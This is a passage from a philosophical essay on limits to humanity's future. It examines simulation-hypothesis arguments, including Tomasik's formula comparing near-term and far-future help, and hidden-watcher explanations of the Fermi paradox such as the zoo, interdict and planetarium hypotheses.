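We have some evidence about what a simulator would tolerate. Schwitzgebel observes that giving Hitler a heart attack would have prevented enormous suffering and surprised nobody. If we live in a simulation, its makers either couldn't do such things or preferred not to, and he thinks the second is more likely. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, replies that this is the problem of evil, which arises for any creator, and that the traditional answers are about as convincing for a simulator as for a god.

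Either way, the evidence is mostly about the simulators' kindness, and much less about whether they would protect their own resources. A simulator who ignored a famine might well act when its subjects started turning planets into computers, because simulating the computers would take extra resources and the famine didn't. Such an intervention would be a conditional limit, as would one that rewarded good conduct.

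### A world rendered only in part

If a simulator saves computing power on distant galaxies, as Bostrom suggests, the 20 billion within our reach might be little more than patterns of light. When a probe arrived at one, the simulator would have to create something for it to land on, fake the probe's reports or end the simulation. In the first two cases, our descendants could settle only what the simulator was willing to simulate.

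The parts a simulation leaves out might be much nearer to us. Schwitzgebel puts the probability that we live in a simulation at about 0.1% to 1%. But if we do, he thinks there is a substantial chance, perhaps 10%, 50% or even 90%, that it is too small to contain most of what we care about. It might consist of one city, with a false screen at its edge, invented news from elsewhere and false memories for anyone who seems to have travelled. It might have started five minutes ago and have five minutes left. He thinks small simulations are likely because they need fewer resources, and notes that our own simulations rarely model billions of individual people.

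Chalmers doubts that simulating one city would take so little computation. Suppose he remembers a long video call from New York with Schwitzgebel in California. If only New York exists, something must have produced Schwitzgebel's side of the conversation, and Chalmers would have noticed a crude imitation. The same is true of everyone else New Yorkers have had long conversations with, and of the people those people talk to. The simulator would soon have to simulate most of the world. Chalmers therefore thinks the serious alternatives are very large simulations and tiny ones, such as a person alone in a room for a few minutes.

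He then calculates that even if there were a million one-person simulations for every simulation of a billion people, a thousand times as many people would live in the large ones. He leans towards thinking that we would be in a large simulation, but gives at least a one-in-ten chance that we would be in a small one. This seems right as far as population size goes.

The same counting does not make *long* simulations more likely. Every full simulation of the early twenty-first century contains about eight billion people in that period, whether it stops in 2100 or continues for a billion years. If most simulations that include our period are short, someone living in it is probably in a short one.

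Hanson says that we should base decisions on a weighted average over the worlds we might be living in, so even a small chance of being simulated should have some influence. Other things being equal, he thinks we should "live more for today" and care less about others, since people far away may be crude fakes. He also advises us to be entertaining, take part in important events and keep any famous people around us interested, in case the simulation is being run for them.

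Bostrom is more cautious than Hanson. He thinks the practical implications are not very radical, and that ordinary scientific study of our world remains the best guide to how its makers set it up. Hanson's more colourful recommendations depend heavily on future tastes resembling ours. His advice to live for today needs only the weaker assumption that most simulations are short, but he gives it to people with the usual mixture of human desires, including the desire to go on living. Someone who only wants to do as much good as possible has to compare how much good she can do now with how much she can do in the far future.

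### Comparing near and far

Tomasik tries to answer that question with a formula. He worries about "far-future fanaticism", the view that the far future is so important that the effects of our actions on beings alive today hardly matter except through their long-term consequences. His main concern is suffering, especially among wild animals. His example of near-term help is replacing lawns with gravel, so that fewer insects live and suffer there. His example of long-term help is spreading the idea that simulating whole ecosystems in detail would be wrong. For simplicity, he assumes that each action affects only the period it targets.

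He measures experience in "sent-years". One sent-year is the amount of experience in a year of a typical human life, and simpler minds such as those of insects count for less. The formula uses the following quantities. (N is no longer the number of simulations, as it was in Bostrom's argument.)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C | Number of civilisations that are about to colonise space |
| N | Average number of sent-years that such a civilisation will later run on its computers |
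| E | Number of sent-years on Earth in the near term, say the next century or two |
| f_C | Fraction of the C civilisations that are biological humans on an Earth |
| f_E | Fraction of E that is human experience |
| f_N | Fraction of all the later computed experience that belongs to simulated people who think they are humans on Earth, in simulations that include most of the people and animals who seem to exist |
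| P_b | Probability that a person who thinks she is on Earth before space colonisation is biological |
| T | Value of influencing one sent-year in the far future, relative to one on Earth now |
| D | Discount for how much harder it is to help anyone in the far future |
| L | Expected value of an action aimed at the far future |
| S | Expected value of an action aimed at the near term |

The derivation begins with P_b. In a large enough universe there may be many real Earths, and between them they contain C × f_C × E × f_E sent-years of human experience. Simulated people who think they are on Earth have C × N × f_N. If a person should reason as if she were a random member of the combined group, which is SSA, the probability that she is biological is the biological share of the total. C cancels, leaving

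P_b = (f_C × E × f_E) / (N × f_N + f_C × E × f_E).

If she is biological, she may be able to influence the N sent-years of her civilisation's future. Each is worth T times as much as a sent-year now, perhaps because future experiences will be more intense or easier to control, and D reduces the total because such influence is unreliable. If she is simulated, Tomasik assumes that she has no far future to influence, so

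L = P_b × N × T × D.

Near-term help works in both cases, provided that the simulation lasts at least a few decades and contains the beings she wants to help. So S = E, and

L/S = P_b × N × T × D / E.

Substituting the expression for P_b and dividing the top and bottom by N × f_C × f_E gives

L/S = T × D / (E/N + F), where F = f_N / (f_C × f_E).

If advanced civilisations simulate each kind of young civilisation roughly in proportion to how common it is, F is approximately the fraction of all later computed experience that goes into full simulations of planets at our stage, including their animals.

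In Tomasik's simplest illustration, there are three simulated Earths for each real one, so P_b is 1/4. The far future contains on average 6.5 times as much experience as the near term. L/S is therefore 1/4 × 6.5 × T × D, or about 1.6 × T × D. Without the simulations, L/S would be 6.5 × T × D.

### Why a bigger future stops helping

In Tomasik's formula, the importance of the far future grows in proportion to N only while N is small. This limits the usual argument for favouring the far future, which is based on its size. If N is a trillion times larger than we thought, the far future may not matter a trillion times more. A larger N means that a biological person can influence more, but if a constant share of computing goes into simulations of our period, it also means more simulated people. Once they greatly outnumber biological people, doubling N doubles a biological person's influence but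 halves P_b, so the two effects cancel.

The table illustrates the effect by comparing a case with no simulations of our period with one where F is one in a million. Both cases assume that T × D is 10.

| N/E (far-future experience relative to near-term) | L/S if F = 0 | L/S if F = 10^-6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 10,000 | about 9,990 |
| 10^6 | 10^7 | 5 × 10^6 |
| 10^9 | 10^10 | about 10^7 |
| 10^30 | 10^31 | about 10^7 |

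In the right-hand column, the ratio can never exceed T × D / F, however large the future is. Tomasik thinks N/E may well be more than 10^30, in which case simulations reduce the advantage of the far future by a factor of at least 10^24. But P_b then becomes extremely small, about one in 10^24 in the bottom row of the table.

Because E/N is negligible, near-term help is better only if T × D is smaller than F. F is a fraction of all computed experience, so it cannot be greater than 1. If a far-future sent-year matters at least as much as a present one, simulations alone therefore cannot make near-term help the better choice. The future also has to be hard to influence. Tomasik acknowledges that without the discount D, focusing on the far future would clearly be better.

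### Guessing the inputs

Tomasik takes T to be 10^4. Many future simulations, especially scientific ones, would contain ordinary emotions. But if just 0.01% of the far future's experience were 10^8 times as intense as ours, the average intensity would be about 10^4 times ours.

He takes D to be 10^-3, the product of two guesses. He might be 75% confident that an action will reduce the number of wild animals in the near term and 25% confident that it will do the opposite, a difference of 50 percentage points. For the far future he would be more like 53% confident of doing good rather than harm, a difference of 6 points, so he discounts by about a factor of ten. He discounts by another factor of 100 because later generations, or AIs whose values drift, may undo whatever we achieve. He allows that this second discount may be too large for people trying to prevent human extinction, because survival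 is harder to undo than a change in values.

He takes F to be 10^-6. He supposes that one part in 10,000 of future experience will be in ancestor simulations of some kind, which is what we would expect if there were a 0.05% chance that mature civilisations devote 20% of it to them. He further supposes that 1% of those simulations cover a period like ours, since simulators may also be interested in the origin of life, prehistory and the early years after a planet's technological take-off. With these values,

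L/S ≈ 10^4 × 10^-3 / 10^-6 = 10^7.

So on Tomasik's own estimate, aiming at the far future is still about ten million times better than aiming at the near term.

It doesn't take wild assumptions to reverse this. Suppose that far-future experience is no more intense or controllable than ours, so that T = 1. Suppose also that our influence on it is a thousand times weaker than Tomasik guesses, so that D = 10^-6, and that simulations of our period are ten times as common, so that F = 10^-5. Then

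L/S ≈ 1 × 10^-6 / 10^-5 = 0.1,

and near-term help is ten times better. These are not Tomasik's values, though he does say that T would be close to 1 if most simulations were for scientific or historical research.

All these inputs are guesses. Tomasik thinks the share of computing that goes into simulating planets like ours could be close to 100% or below 10^-15. With his values for T and D, that uncertainty alone makes L/S range from about 10 to more than 10^16. He deliberately set his estimates higher than he thinks likely, because rare extreme values can dominate an expected value. The formula is more useful for showing what the comparison depends on than for settling it. Tomasik favours a mixture of near-term work, far-future work and research into the question, but says that someone who simply maximised expected value might favour mostly far-future work.

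### Simulations that last

The formula gives simulated people no far future. If some simulations ran for billions of years, their inhabitants would have one, and L would be larger. But a civilisation whose computers can run N sent-years can produce at most N sent-years of simulated future, so counting these futures would at most double L on average. Tomasik thinks that a civilisation would probably produce something like N/100 sent-years.

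Long simulations weaken Tomasik's argument more by lowering F. Suppose that a civilisation runs two simulations, each a fifth as long as its own history, and that only 10^-20 of the experience in each comes before space colonisation. If we ignore the civilisation's other computing, F is then 10^-20, and with T and D unchanged, L/S rises to 10^21. In general, if simulators gave each part of history attention in proportion to its share of experience, F would be about as tiny as E/N, and the far future would again dominate by an astronomical factor. Tomasik's argument therefore depends on simulators being unusually interested in times like ours.

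They might be, for the reason he gives about the period's importance. He also argues that we should not be confident that F is anywhere near 10^-20. Even if base reality had unlimited computing power and ran whole universes from beginning to end, civilisations inside those universes would probably run their own simulations, which would be shorter because less computing power would be available.

This reply is stronger than it sounds, because the result depends roughly on the expected value of F. Suppose there is a 99% chance that F is almost zero and a 1% chance that it is 10^-6. The expected value is then 10^-8, which gives an L/S of 10^9. The far future gains a factor of 100 over Tomasik's estimate, but this is tiny compared with the factor of 10^24 it lost when simulations were taken into account. Using the expected value of F is also open to dispute.

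### Acting as if we were in base reality

Many people respond to the simulation argument by saying they should assume they are in base reality, because only there could their actions affect the far future. Tomasik quotes a similar remark by Michael Vassar, that if you think you are Napoleon, you should act like Napoleon even if everyone else who thinks so is in a mental institution, because your actions matter a great deal if you are right.

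Whether this works depends on how a person reasons about her own existence and about choice. A woman might be 99% confident that simulations of our period are common and 1% confident that there are none. She uses SSA and causal decision theory, and thinks of herself as one person in one place. If there are no simulations, she is in base reality, and with Tomasik's T and D the far future is 10^31 times as important as the near term. Her 1% credence in that case makes the far future at least 10^29 times as important overall. For her, Vassar's advice is right, and Tomasik's formula applies only if she is almost perfectly certain about F.

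Tomasik answers that she should not think of herself as one person, because if simulated copies of her exist, meaning beings whose decisions exactly mirror hers, they all make the same choice she does. When she helps someone nearby, so do her copies, each in its own simulation. He recalculates L and S by adding up the results across all her copies, biological and simulated, and gets the same formula as before, but it now holds under uncertainty. If there is a 99% chance that there are 10^24 simulated copies of her for each biological one, the expected number is nearly 10^24, so near-term help has an astronomical expected value too.

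An evidential decision theorist can accept this, because her choice is very good evidence of what her copies will do. A causal decision theorist will object that she doesn't cause the copies to do anything. But SIA leads to the same result by another route. It favours worlds with more observers, so the woman's 1% credence that there are no simulations shrinks to about one in 10^26, and L/S returns to about 10^7. Thomas's argument, which also depends on the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people, has the same effect. So the far future's importance is robustly reduced only for people who accept evidential reasoning about copies, or something like SIA. People who reject both can still treat the far future as overwhelmingly important.

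The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks that simulation scenarios start out less probable than others because they are sceptical scenarios, like being deceived by a demon. In the formula, such a penalty multiplies F. If simulated possibilities deserved a thousandth of the usual weight, L/S would rise from 10^7 to 10^10. To cancel the effect of simulations almost completely, the penalty would have to be around 10^24, which is hard to justify by a general distrust of sceptical hypotheses.

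Adding up results across copies also assumes that helping the same person in a million simulations is much better than helping her in one. Some people doubt this, because the million experiences would be identical. Tomasik replies with an argument from a 2006 paper by Bostrom that in an infinite universe every possible human experience probably already occurs somewhere, so if duplicates didn't matter, causing pain would never do harm. He adds that simulations run by different civilisations would probably differ in small details anyway. Both replies seem reasonable, but calculation can't resolve a disagreement about values.

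### Simulated people who feel nothing

If simulated people are not conscious, helping them does no good, which removes the main reason to value near-term help more highly. But the far future also loses most of its value, because nearly all of the 10^58 lives in Bostrom's estimate would be digital. Someone who doubts that simulated people have experiences should also doubt that these lives would be worth anything.

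Saad gives about 60% credence to the claim that large simulations with conscious minds will become feasible, provided that technological progress is not halted in the next century. If we use that figure as the chance that digital minds can be conscious, we should multiply both the digital future that a biological person might influence and the good that her simulated copies might do by 0.6. The two factors cancel, so L/S hardly changes. The 10^35 or so biological lives that Bostrom thought possible would remain even if digital minds could not be conscious, but 10^35 is a negligible fraction of 10^58.

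But Tomasik's argument gives someone who is *certain* that computers cannot be conscious almost no reason to shift her attention to the near term. In her view, she has no conscious copies in computer simulations, and 10^35 biological lives are still vastly more than the number of people alive now.

### Influence on the simulators

People in a short simulation might still affect the far future by influencing the simulators. Hanson notes that anyone in a simulation can influence the real world only through whoever is watching. If the simulators are scientists, for instance, they might learn something from us that affects billions of years of real history.

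Tomasik thinks this is a weak objection. Simulators who wanted to discover new facts about the universe would do better to ask an advanced AI than to simulate a planet of primates, few of whom do any research. They might also have values we would hate to promote. And if they only wanted to see how civilisations develop, they would learn that whatever we did, so their curiosity gives us no reason to do one thing rather than another.

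He also says that our simulation would be one of a great many and would therefore add very little, like one response to a survey of 5,000 people. This fits poorly with the rest of his argument. If a person should count the effects of all her copies when she helps someone nearby, she should also count them all when she influences the simulators, and a person who could determine thousands of survey responses would have considerable influence over the result. His other replies don't have this problem. The difficulty with trying to influence the simulators is that we have no idea which way to influence them.

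Tomasik takes more seriously a different kind of influence, which threatens near-term help itself. Suppose that people shrink wildlife habitats to reduce the suffering of wild animals, and that they live in a simulation that models every animal's nervous system. With fewer animals to model, each simulation would need less computing power, and the simulators might use the spare power to run more copies of Earth. If a 10% reduction in wildlife led to 10% more simulations, total suffering would hardly fall. He calls this "important and worrying", though he doubts that the effects would cancel so fully. Some of the computing power presumably goes on things like weather, so removing a tenth of the animals would free less than a tenth of it. Scientists who needed only a certain number of simulations also might not run more just because each one took less computing power.

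## Hidden watchers: the zoo, interdict and planetarium hypotheses

Unlike a simulator, a watcher would live in our universe and need machines and energy to watch us, and we might expect to notice some of this. We have noticed nothing so far, and anyone who believes in watchers has to explain why. The best-known explanations were first proposed to answer the more general question of why we see no sign of extraterrestrial life.

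### The Fermi question

Over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was, meaning extraterrestrials. He never published anything on the subject, and according to Centauri Dreams' *The Fermi Question* (2015), the term "Fermi paradox" did not appear in print for another 27 years. The argument now named after him owes more to Michael Hart, who reasoned in 1975 that other civilisations would be here if they existed, so their absence means they probably don't. This is hard to dismiss because there has been plenty of time for them to arrive. *Fermi's Paradox* (Ćirković, 2009) gives between a million and 100 million years for colonising the Galaxy, and Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, 45 times the longer figure.

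### Three ways to go unseen

John Ball proposed the zoo hypothesis in 1973. Centauri Dreams' *Life Elsewhere?* (2024) quotes an abstract in which he wrote that extraterrestrial life may be "almost ubiquitous" but has set us aside "as part of a wilderness area or zoo". Olaf Stapledon had already imagined a similar idea in his novel *Star Maker* (1937). The hypothesis leaves open why other civilisations would do this. They might want to protect us, study us or wait until we are mature enough to join them. Ball's claim also doesn't depend on whether there is one such civilisation or a million, or on how they reached their decision.

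Martyn Fogg's interdict hypothesis of 1987 is more specific. In his computer model, the first civilisations filled the Galaxy before the Solar System formed. Fogg supposed that once they had nowhere left to settle, they turned to exchanging knowledge and agreed not to interfere with planets that have life of their own. On this account, Earth has always been inside somebody's territory, and an agreement among many civilisations protects it. A zoo could exist without such an agreement if just one civilisation were close enough to reach us.

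In the zoo and interdict hypotheses, aliens hide themselves but leave the rest of the sky as it is. *The Planetarium Hypothesis* (Baxter, 2001) suggests that the sky might be fake too, perhaps a kind of virtual reality designed to make the universe look empty. This idea resembles the simulation hypothesis, and its extreme form, in which Earth and its people are also simulated, is a version of that hypothesis. But Baxter's builders live in the same universe as we do and need energy from real stars. The people they deceive might be physical beings living on a real Earth under an artificial sky.

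### The cost of a false sky

Because the builders are subject to known physics, Baxter could estimate how large a region they could fake. He asked what a *perfect* simulation, one that no conceivable test could distinguish from the real thing, would need. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein had shown that a region can hold at most about 2.5 × 10^43 bits of information multiplied by its mass in kilograms and its radius in metres. The physicist Stephen Webb says in *If the Universe Is Teeming with Aliens* that this limit is about a megabit for a hydrogen atom and about 10^39 times as much for a human being. Thermodynamics then gives the energy needed to build a simulation containing that much information.

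To work out which civilisations would have enough energy to do it, Baxter used a scale that the astrophysicist Nikolai Kardashev devised in 1964, which ranks them by the energy they control. The power figures below come from Universe Today's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox VII*, and the regions come from Webb's account of Baxter's results.

| Civilisation | Power | Largest region it could fake perfectly |
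|---|---|---|
| Type I, using the energy of a planet | about 4 × 10^12 watts | 10,000 square kilometres of Earth's surface, to a height of 1 kilometre |
| Type II, using the energy of a star | about 4 × 10^26 watts | Enough to deceive Columbus, but perhaps not Captain Cook |
| Type III, using the energy of a galaxy | about 4 × 10^37 watts | A sphere with a radius of about 100 times the distance from Earth to the Sun |

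Even a Type I civilisation could not have perfectly copied the ancient Sumerian empire. At the other extreme, Baxter concluded that no conceivable machine could perfectly contain a single human culture spread over about 100 light years. A sphere that wide has roughly 30 trillion times the volume of the one in the table's bottom row.

When Webb prepared his second edition, the Voyager 1 probe was already 127 times as far from the Sun as Earth is. He concluded that we do not live in a perfect simulation run by a Type III civilisation. This conclusion seems too quick, because the limit of 100 times Earth's distance is a round number from a rough calculation, and Voyager 1's few old instruments could detect only gross errors. A builder who only wanted to deceive us could leave out most of the detail, as Bostrom's simulators could. Webb accepts that we might live in an imperfect simulation.

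Baxter's figures are therefore a poor guide to how large a false sky could be, but they are better evidence about what happens when a civilisation travels outward. Each new colony adds people, telescopes and laboratories, and the colonies can compare results. The builders have to keep the false sky consistent with all these observations, so the deception becomes harder to maintain. Eventually they would have to let the travellers find a flaw or stop them going further.

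Universe Today suggests that the builders might have planned for this by giving us physics that makes travel difficult, with a high escape velocity from Earth and a universal speed limit. But Baxter's estimates of 100 Earth–Sun distances and 100 light years assume that the builders obey the physics we measure. If they invented the speed limit to keep us at home, we can't estimate how much energy they have, and Baxter's figures lose their basis.

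Webb objects mainly that the planetarium hypothesis is needlessly complicated. When we see someone throw a ball, it is simpler to suppose that the ball is real than that a machine is calculating its path and showing us the result. He also finds it close to paranoid to imagine that a civilisation would use the energy of a galaxy to persuade us that nobody is there. Baxter himself offered the idea only as a possibility to eliminate.

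### What we could not do, and when

Each hypothesis implies different limits. Ball, Fogg and Baxter wrote about contact, not artificial intelligence, so the superintelligence column is inferred from what the watchers would have to do to stay hidden.

| Hypothesis | Contact | Leaving the Solar System | Building superintelligence | Settling other stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoo | Impossible now, but perhaps allowed once we mature | Allowed so far, at least for probes | No obvious reason to stop it | In doubt once we approach stars that the keepers use |
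| Interdict | Impossible while the agreement lasts | Allowed so far, at least for probes | Stopping it would itself be interference | In doubt almost at once, since others already hold the surrounding stars |
| Planetarium | Impossible, as the false sky contains nobody | Possible as far as the builders can keep up the deception | No extra cost if Earth is real, but possibly a large one if Earth is simulated | Impossible beyond about 100 light years if the deception has to be perfect |

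A ban on interference restricts the watchers more than it restricts us. If they took it literally, they would have to let us do whatever we liked at home, even if it might destroy us. But a probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would reach the nearest star in a little over 40 years, and anyone living there would have to hide from it, disable it or reveal themselves. So watchers who have tolerated everything we have done so far might start to intervene within a few centuries.

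If the watchers in the zoo hypothesis end a civilisation's isolation once it matures, the limit they impose is conditional. The energy limit on a planetarium is fixed, although its builders could switch it off and let us see the real sky.

### The single dissenter

The main objection to the zoo hypothesis is that it requires every civilisation able to reach us to cooperate. A single message or spacecraft from one that disagreed would end the secrecy. If each civilisation decides independently and has a 99% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that 100 of them all do so is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For 1,000 civilisations, it is about one in 23,000.

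The silence also has to last. *Can the 'Zoo Hypothesis' Be Saved?* (Centauri Dreams, 2024) quotes Ian Crawford and Dirk Schulze-Makuch, who published a paper on the hypothesis in *Nature Astronomy*. They observe that the rules might have had to hold for billions of years, since nobody appears to have interfered with Earth's biosphere either. David Brin had pointed out decades earlier that stars orbit the Galaxy at different rates, so our neighbours change over time. A policy that only our present neighbours followed would not have protected Earth for long. Webb adds that news can't travel faster than light, so keepers in one region could abandon the policy long before anyone else found out. Free Astronomy Magazine (2024) objects that the hypothesis therefore requires something like a galactic government, much as in *Star Trek*.

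Amri Wandel has tried to shorten the period of silence that needs explaining. If extraterrestrials are interested only in technological societies, they need to have kept quiet for a few thousand years at most, and perhaps only a few hundred, which makes the lack of contact much easier to explain. But watchers who had no interest in Earth before then had no reason to protect it, so Wandel's suggestion does not explain why none of them settled here during the billions of years when Earth had only simpler life.

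Hiding would not be easy even if every civilisation agreed to it. All civilisations produce waste heat, which astronomers already look for, and Crawford and Schulze-Makuch note that space travel leaves debris, some of which should drift into the Solar System. The more civilisations there have been, the more heat and debris they must conceal. The objections about secrecy and dissent are weaker if there are few watchers, and weakest if there is only one.

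### Could one civilisation set the rule?

In 2011 Thomas Hair proposed that the first civilisation in the Galaxy might have influenced how all the others developed. *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (Forgan 2011) describes his method. Hair assumed that the dates at which civilisations become able to receive interstellar messages follow a bell curve, then drew sets of dates at random and measured the gap between the earliest and the next. In his model the first civilisation might be alone for up to 300 million years. It could then meet each newcomer with established customs, including leaving primitive planets alone.

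Duncan Forgan, an astronomer, objected that Hair had considered only time and not distance. Suppose one civilisation emerges T years after another and d light years away. The older one can influence it from the beginning only if a signal has time to arrive, which means that

H = c²T² − d²

must not be negative, where c is the speed of light, or 1 in these units. If the younger civilisation emerges 5,000 years later and 20,000 light years away, H is 25 million minus 400 million, which is negative, so it will develop its own ideas before it hears from anybody. If it emerges 50,000 years later, H is positive.

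Forgan placed up to 10,000 civilisations at random in a ring around the centre of the Galaxy, between about 23,000 and 29,000 light years out, and drew their dates from Hair's bell curves. He calculated H for each civilisation and the next one to emerge, and ran the model 10,000 times at each of five settings. H kept switching between positive and negative. He then used simulated galaxies with more realistic stars and planets. In a version where complex life was rare, the chain from each civilisation to the next broke at least once in each of the 30 runs. In a more crowded version, H was negative almost throughout. Forgan concluded that a single culture was unlikely to dominate the Galaxy and that several separate cultures would probably form.

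There are two reasons to doubt that the result is this strong. The first is that some of the numbers look wrong. Light crosses the Galaxy in roughly 100,000 years, yet the chain kept breaking in a simulation where the gaps between civilisations were as long as 300 million years. Forgan interprets an H of about 2,000, with distances in kiloparsecs, as a head start of some 50 million years. The square root of that H is about 45 kiloparsecs, which light covers in less than 150,000 years. He seems to have used a speed of light hundreds of times too low. With the correct speed, a break would occur only when two civilisations emerged within about 100,000 years of each other. That would still happen in a crowded galaxy, but much less often.

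The other reason is that a broken link does not matter if an older civilisation still exists. Suppose one civilisation emerges, a second follows ten million years later, and a third emerges 1,000 years after that on the far side of the Galaxy. The second cannot reach the third in time, so H is negative, but signals from the first have been arriving at both places for nearly ten million years. Forgan acknowledges that one very long-lived civilisation could repair the chain in this way, but he regards the need for one as a weakness of the zoo hypothesis because it adds an improbable assumption.

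Forgan's later paper, *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (2016), also accounts for how long civilisations last. The earliest civilisation in each simulated galaxy leads a group, and every later one joins if a signal could have reached it before it emerged and while both were still alive. Those that cannot join start their own groups. A single group at the end would be a "Galactic Club", able to agree on rules for everyone, while several would be "Galactic Cliques". He ran the simulation 30 times for each setting.

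With an average lifetime of 100,000 years, there was usually more than one group. If more than 1,000 civilisations emerged very close together, with a standard deviation of a million years, they formed about three groups. If the standard deviation was 100 million years, every civilisation was on its own until there were more than 300 of them, presumably because most had died out before the next appeared. When civilisations are short-lived, a long gap after the first one makes it harder for that civilisation to set the rules, whereas Hair had thought a long gap would help. In runs with 500 civilisations, a single group formed only if the average lifetime was at least about 250,000 years. Forgan concludes, more strictly, that all civilisations would have to last much longer than a million years and also emerge fairly close together.

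He also concludes that one ancient, long-lived civilisation would fail to unite the Galaxy. But in the runs he bases this on, lifetimes varied widely around a low average, and the longest-lived civilisation was not necessarily the oldest. If the first civilisation had a head start of a million years and still existed today, its signals would have reached the home of every later civilisation before that civilisation emerged.

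These models are stronger evidence against a zoo that depends on many short-lived civilisations happening to share the same customs than against one with a single old and durable keeper. Other civilisations might not oby that keeper, since being told the rules is no reason to follow them. Forgan suggests that a galaxy-wide ban would probably have to be imposed by political or military means, perhaps against the wishes of many of the civilisations it bound.

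### A zoo or nobody

Crawford and Schulze-Makuch know most of these objections and still take the zoo hypothesis seriously, because they think the remaining explanations for the silence are even worse. They ask in their title whether the apparent absence of other technological civilisations is due to "the zoo hypothesis or nothing". If such civilisations were common, they argue, some would have had time to spread everywhere, so either they are hiding or there are almost none. To explain why no dissenting civilisation reveals itself, they borrow Ronald Bracewell's idea that one early "pre-emptive civilisation" may have laid down rules for all the rest.

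Eliminating alternatives in this way makes the zoo more probable, but it also makes it more probable that we are alone. Suppose someone starts with a credence of 20% that nobody else is within reach, 79% that there are civilisations we would have noticed by now, and 1% that we live in a zoo. The silence rules out the second possibility. The other two keep their ratio of 20 to 1, so the credence that nobody else is within reach rises to about 95% and the credence in a zoo to about 5%. The argument favours the zoo only for people who already thought we were unlikely to be alone.

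*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, on Anders Sandberg's site aleph.se, summarises his work with Ord and Eric Drexler on the equation that researchers use to estimate the number of civilisations in the Galaxy. Multiplying single best guesses for each factor often produces a large number. But for several factors, such as the chance that life begins on a suitable planet, nobody knows the right value to within many powers of ten. When the three allowed for the whole range of uncertainty, they found a large probability of little or no alien life, even using optimistic estimates from the existing literature. An empty sky is then not very surprising and needs no hidden watchers to explain it. A follow-up on Centauri Dreams, *Galactic 'Nature Preserves' over Deep Time* (2024), similarly concludes that if the zoo hypothesis is the best of the alternatives, there is very probably no one in our neighbourhood.

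There may also be possibilities other than a zoo or an absence of other civilisations. Ćirković has argued that advanced civilisations might prefer compact, highly efficient homes to empires, because spreading out makes them slower and harder to run. Universe Today describes this as a preference for "optimization" over expansion. Such civilisations could be fairly common without hiding from us or taking any interest in us. But this explanation also has a dissenter problem, because a single expanding civilisation could fill the Galaxy. The preference would have to be almost universal to explain the silence on its own.

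### Rulers who stay hidden

In the zoo hypothesis, the watchers leave us alone for our sake or out of curiosity. Robin Hanson and the philosopher Magnus Vinding have each described a power that would instead watch us to protect itself. It would stay hidden for as long as that suited it, but would not let us become a rival.

Hanson set out his account on his blog in 2021, while considering what reports of unexplained aerial objects would imply if some were genuine. He suggested that a civilisation old enough to reach us might have left the Galaxy looking untouched because it had forbidden its own members to expand. Colonists light years away would be hard to govern. Over millions of years they would change, compete with one another and perhaps come back as enemies, so a civilisation that valued its unity might decide that nobody should leave. The ban would be pointless if another species nearby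 could fill the Galaxy instead. The civilisation would therefore have to make an exception and send a small expedition to watch any neighbour that might one day expand.

Hanson suggests that both species descend from the same early life, which would explain why such a neighbour exists when the rest of the Galaxy seems empty. The Sun formed in a cluster with many other stars, and rocks could have carried microbes between their planets. If life is extremely rare, the only other civilisation in the Galaxy might be a relative of ours that developed millions of years earlier.

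Hanson's account avoids the single-dissenter objection, because only one civilisation has to make the decision. It also explains why we see no waste heat from distant colonies. But it requires five things to be true: life spread between young stars, the other species developed first, it banned expansion, the ban lasted for millions of years, and the species chose to supervise us rather than destroy us. If each had a probability of one in four given the ones before it, the probability of all five would be about one in 1,000. The ban's duration is the hardest to believe, since the ban would have to survive every change of government and values for much longer than our species has existed.

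Vinding argues that a civilisation could spread through a large region and control it while leaving it looking natural. He calls such civilisations "silent cosmic rulers", unlike grabby civilisations, which visibly change the space they hold. A ruler that expects to meet powerful strangers some day may stay hidden to avoid revealing where it is or what it can do. It would also want to know what independently evolved civilisations tend to be like. It could learn a great deal about this by watching a young one develop, and revealing itself would disturb that development.

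Silent rule might require very little equipment. Armstrong and Sandberg's smallest self-copying probe weighed 30 grams. If the Galaxy has 400 billion stars, the upper estimate, one probe for each would weigh about 12 million tonnes in total, roughly the mass of an asteroid 200 metres across. Each probe could lie dormant until something nearby began to build starships, then copy itself until there were enough machines to intervene. We would have almost no chance of finding one. A ruler that used the energy of its stars would be much easier to detect, so small probes mainly help to explain rulers who are willing to leave most of their territory idle. They might be saving it for later, or care more about security than about growth.

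Our own existence fits this picture fairly well. Grabby civilisations stop others from arising in the space they hold, so young civilisations like ours can appear only where no one has arrived or where those who have arrived hold back. This removes one objection to silent rulers, that a power strong enough to control our region would have occupied Earth long ago. It doesn't show that such rulers are common, because empty regions would produce young civilisations too.

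We would lose much more under a hidden ruler than under a zoo keeper who only avoids contact. If the ruler confined us to the Solar System, we could hope for something like 10^27 lives, Newberry's estimate for a fully settled Solar System. That is a tiny fraction of either of Bostrom's totals for the reachable universe. The ruler might impose this limit when we launched our first starships, or earlier. A superintelligence could design self-copying probes and send them out faster than a ruler could respond, so a cautious ruler might act before anyone built a superintelligence. But it might welcome a superintelligence that it could trust to enforce its ban on expansion. How we designed our AI systems would then affect what the ruler allowed us to do.

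### Hiding from fear, and destroying newcomers

Other explanations of the silence also involve hidden powers, but not watchers who tolerate us. Under the "dark forest" hypothesis, named after a novel by Liu Cixin, civilisations hide because they fear one another. Nobody can tell whether a stranger is friendly, and one that is weak today may be dangerous in a thousand years. The safest course is to keep quiet and, in the harsher versions, to attack anyone who gives away their position. A civilisation that hides only out of fear may not know we exist, and it sets no rules for us.

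The "berserker" hypothesis, named after stories by Fred Saberhagen, supposes that self-copying machines roam the Galaxy destroying life or technology wherever they find it. Unlike the zoo hypothesis, it does not require civilisations to agree with one another. A single dissenting civilisation that built such machines could silence the whole Galaxy, even if every other civilisation was peaceful and the machines' makers had died out long ago.

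We have some evidence against destroyers that would attack any planet with life. Earth's atmosphere has held enough oxygen to reveal life for around two billion years, and nobody has sterilised the planet. Any destroyers near us must be waiting for signs of technology. Ours have been travelling outward for little more than a century, so a response from a base 1,000 light years away could not have arrived yet. Machines already in the Solar System would have had time to act, so their inaction is mild evidence that they are not there or are not hostile. Centauri Dreams reports the objection that attacking is risky, because the victims may shoot back and a civilisation holding many star systems would be very hard to wipe out. This gives a destroyer a reason to strike early, while its target still has only one planet.

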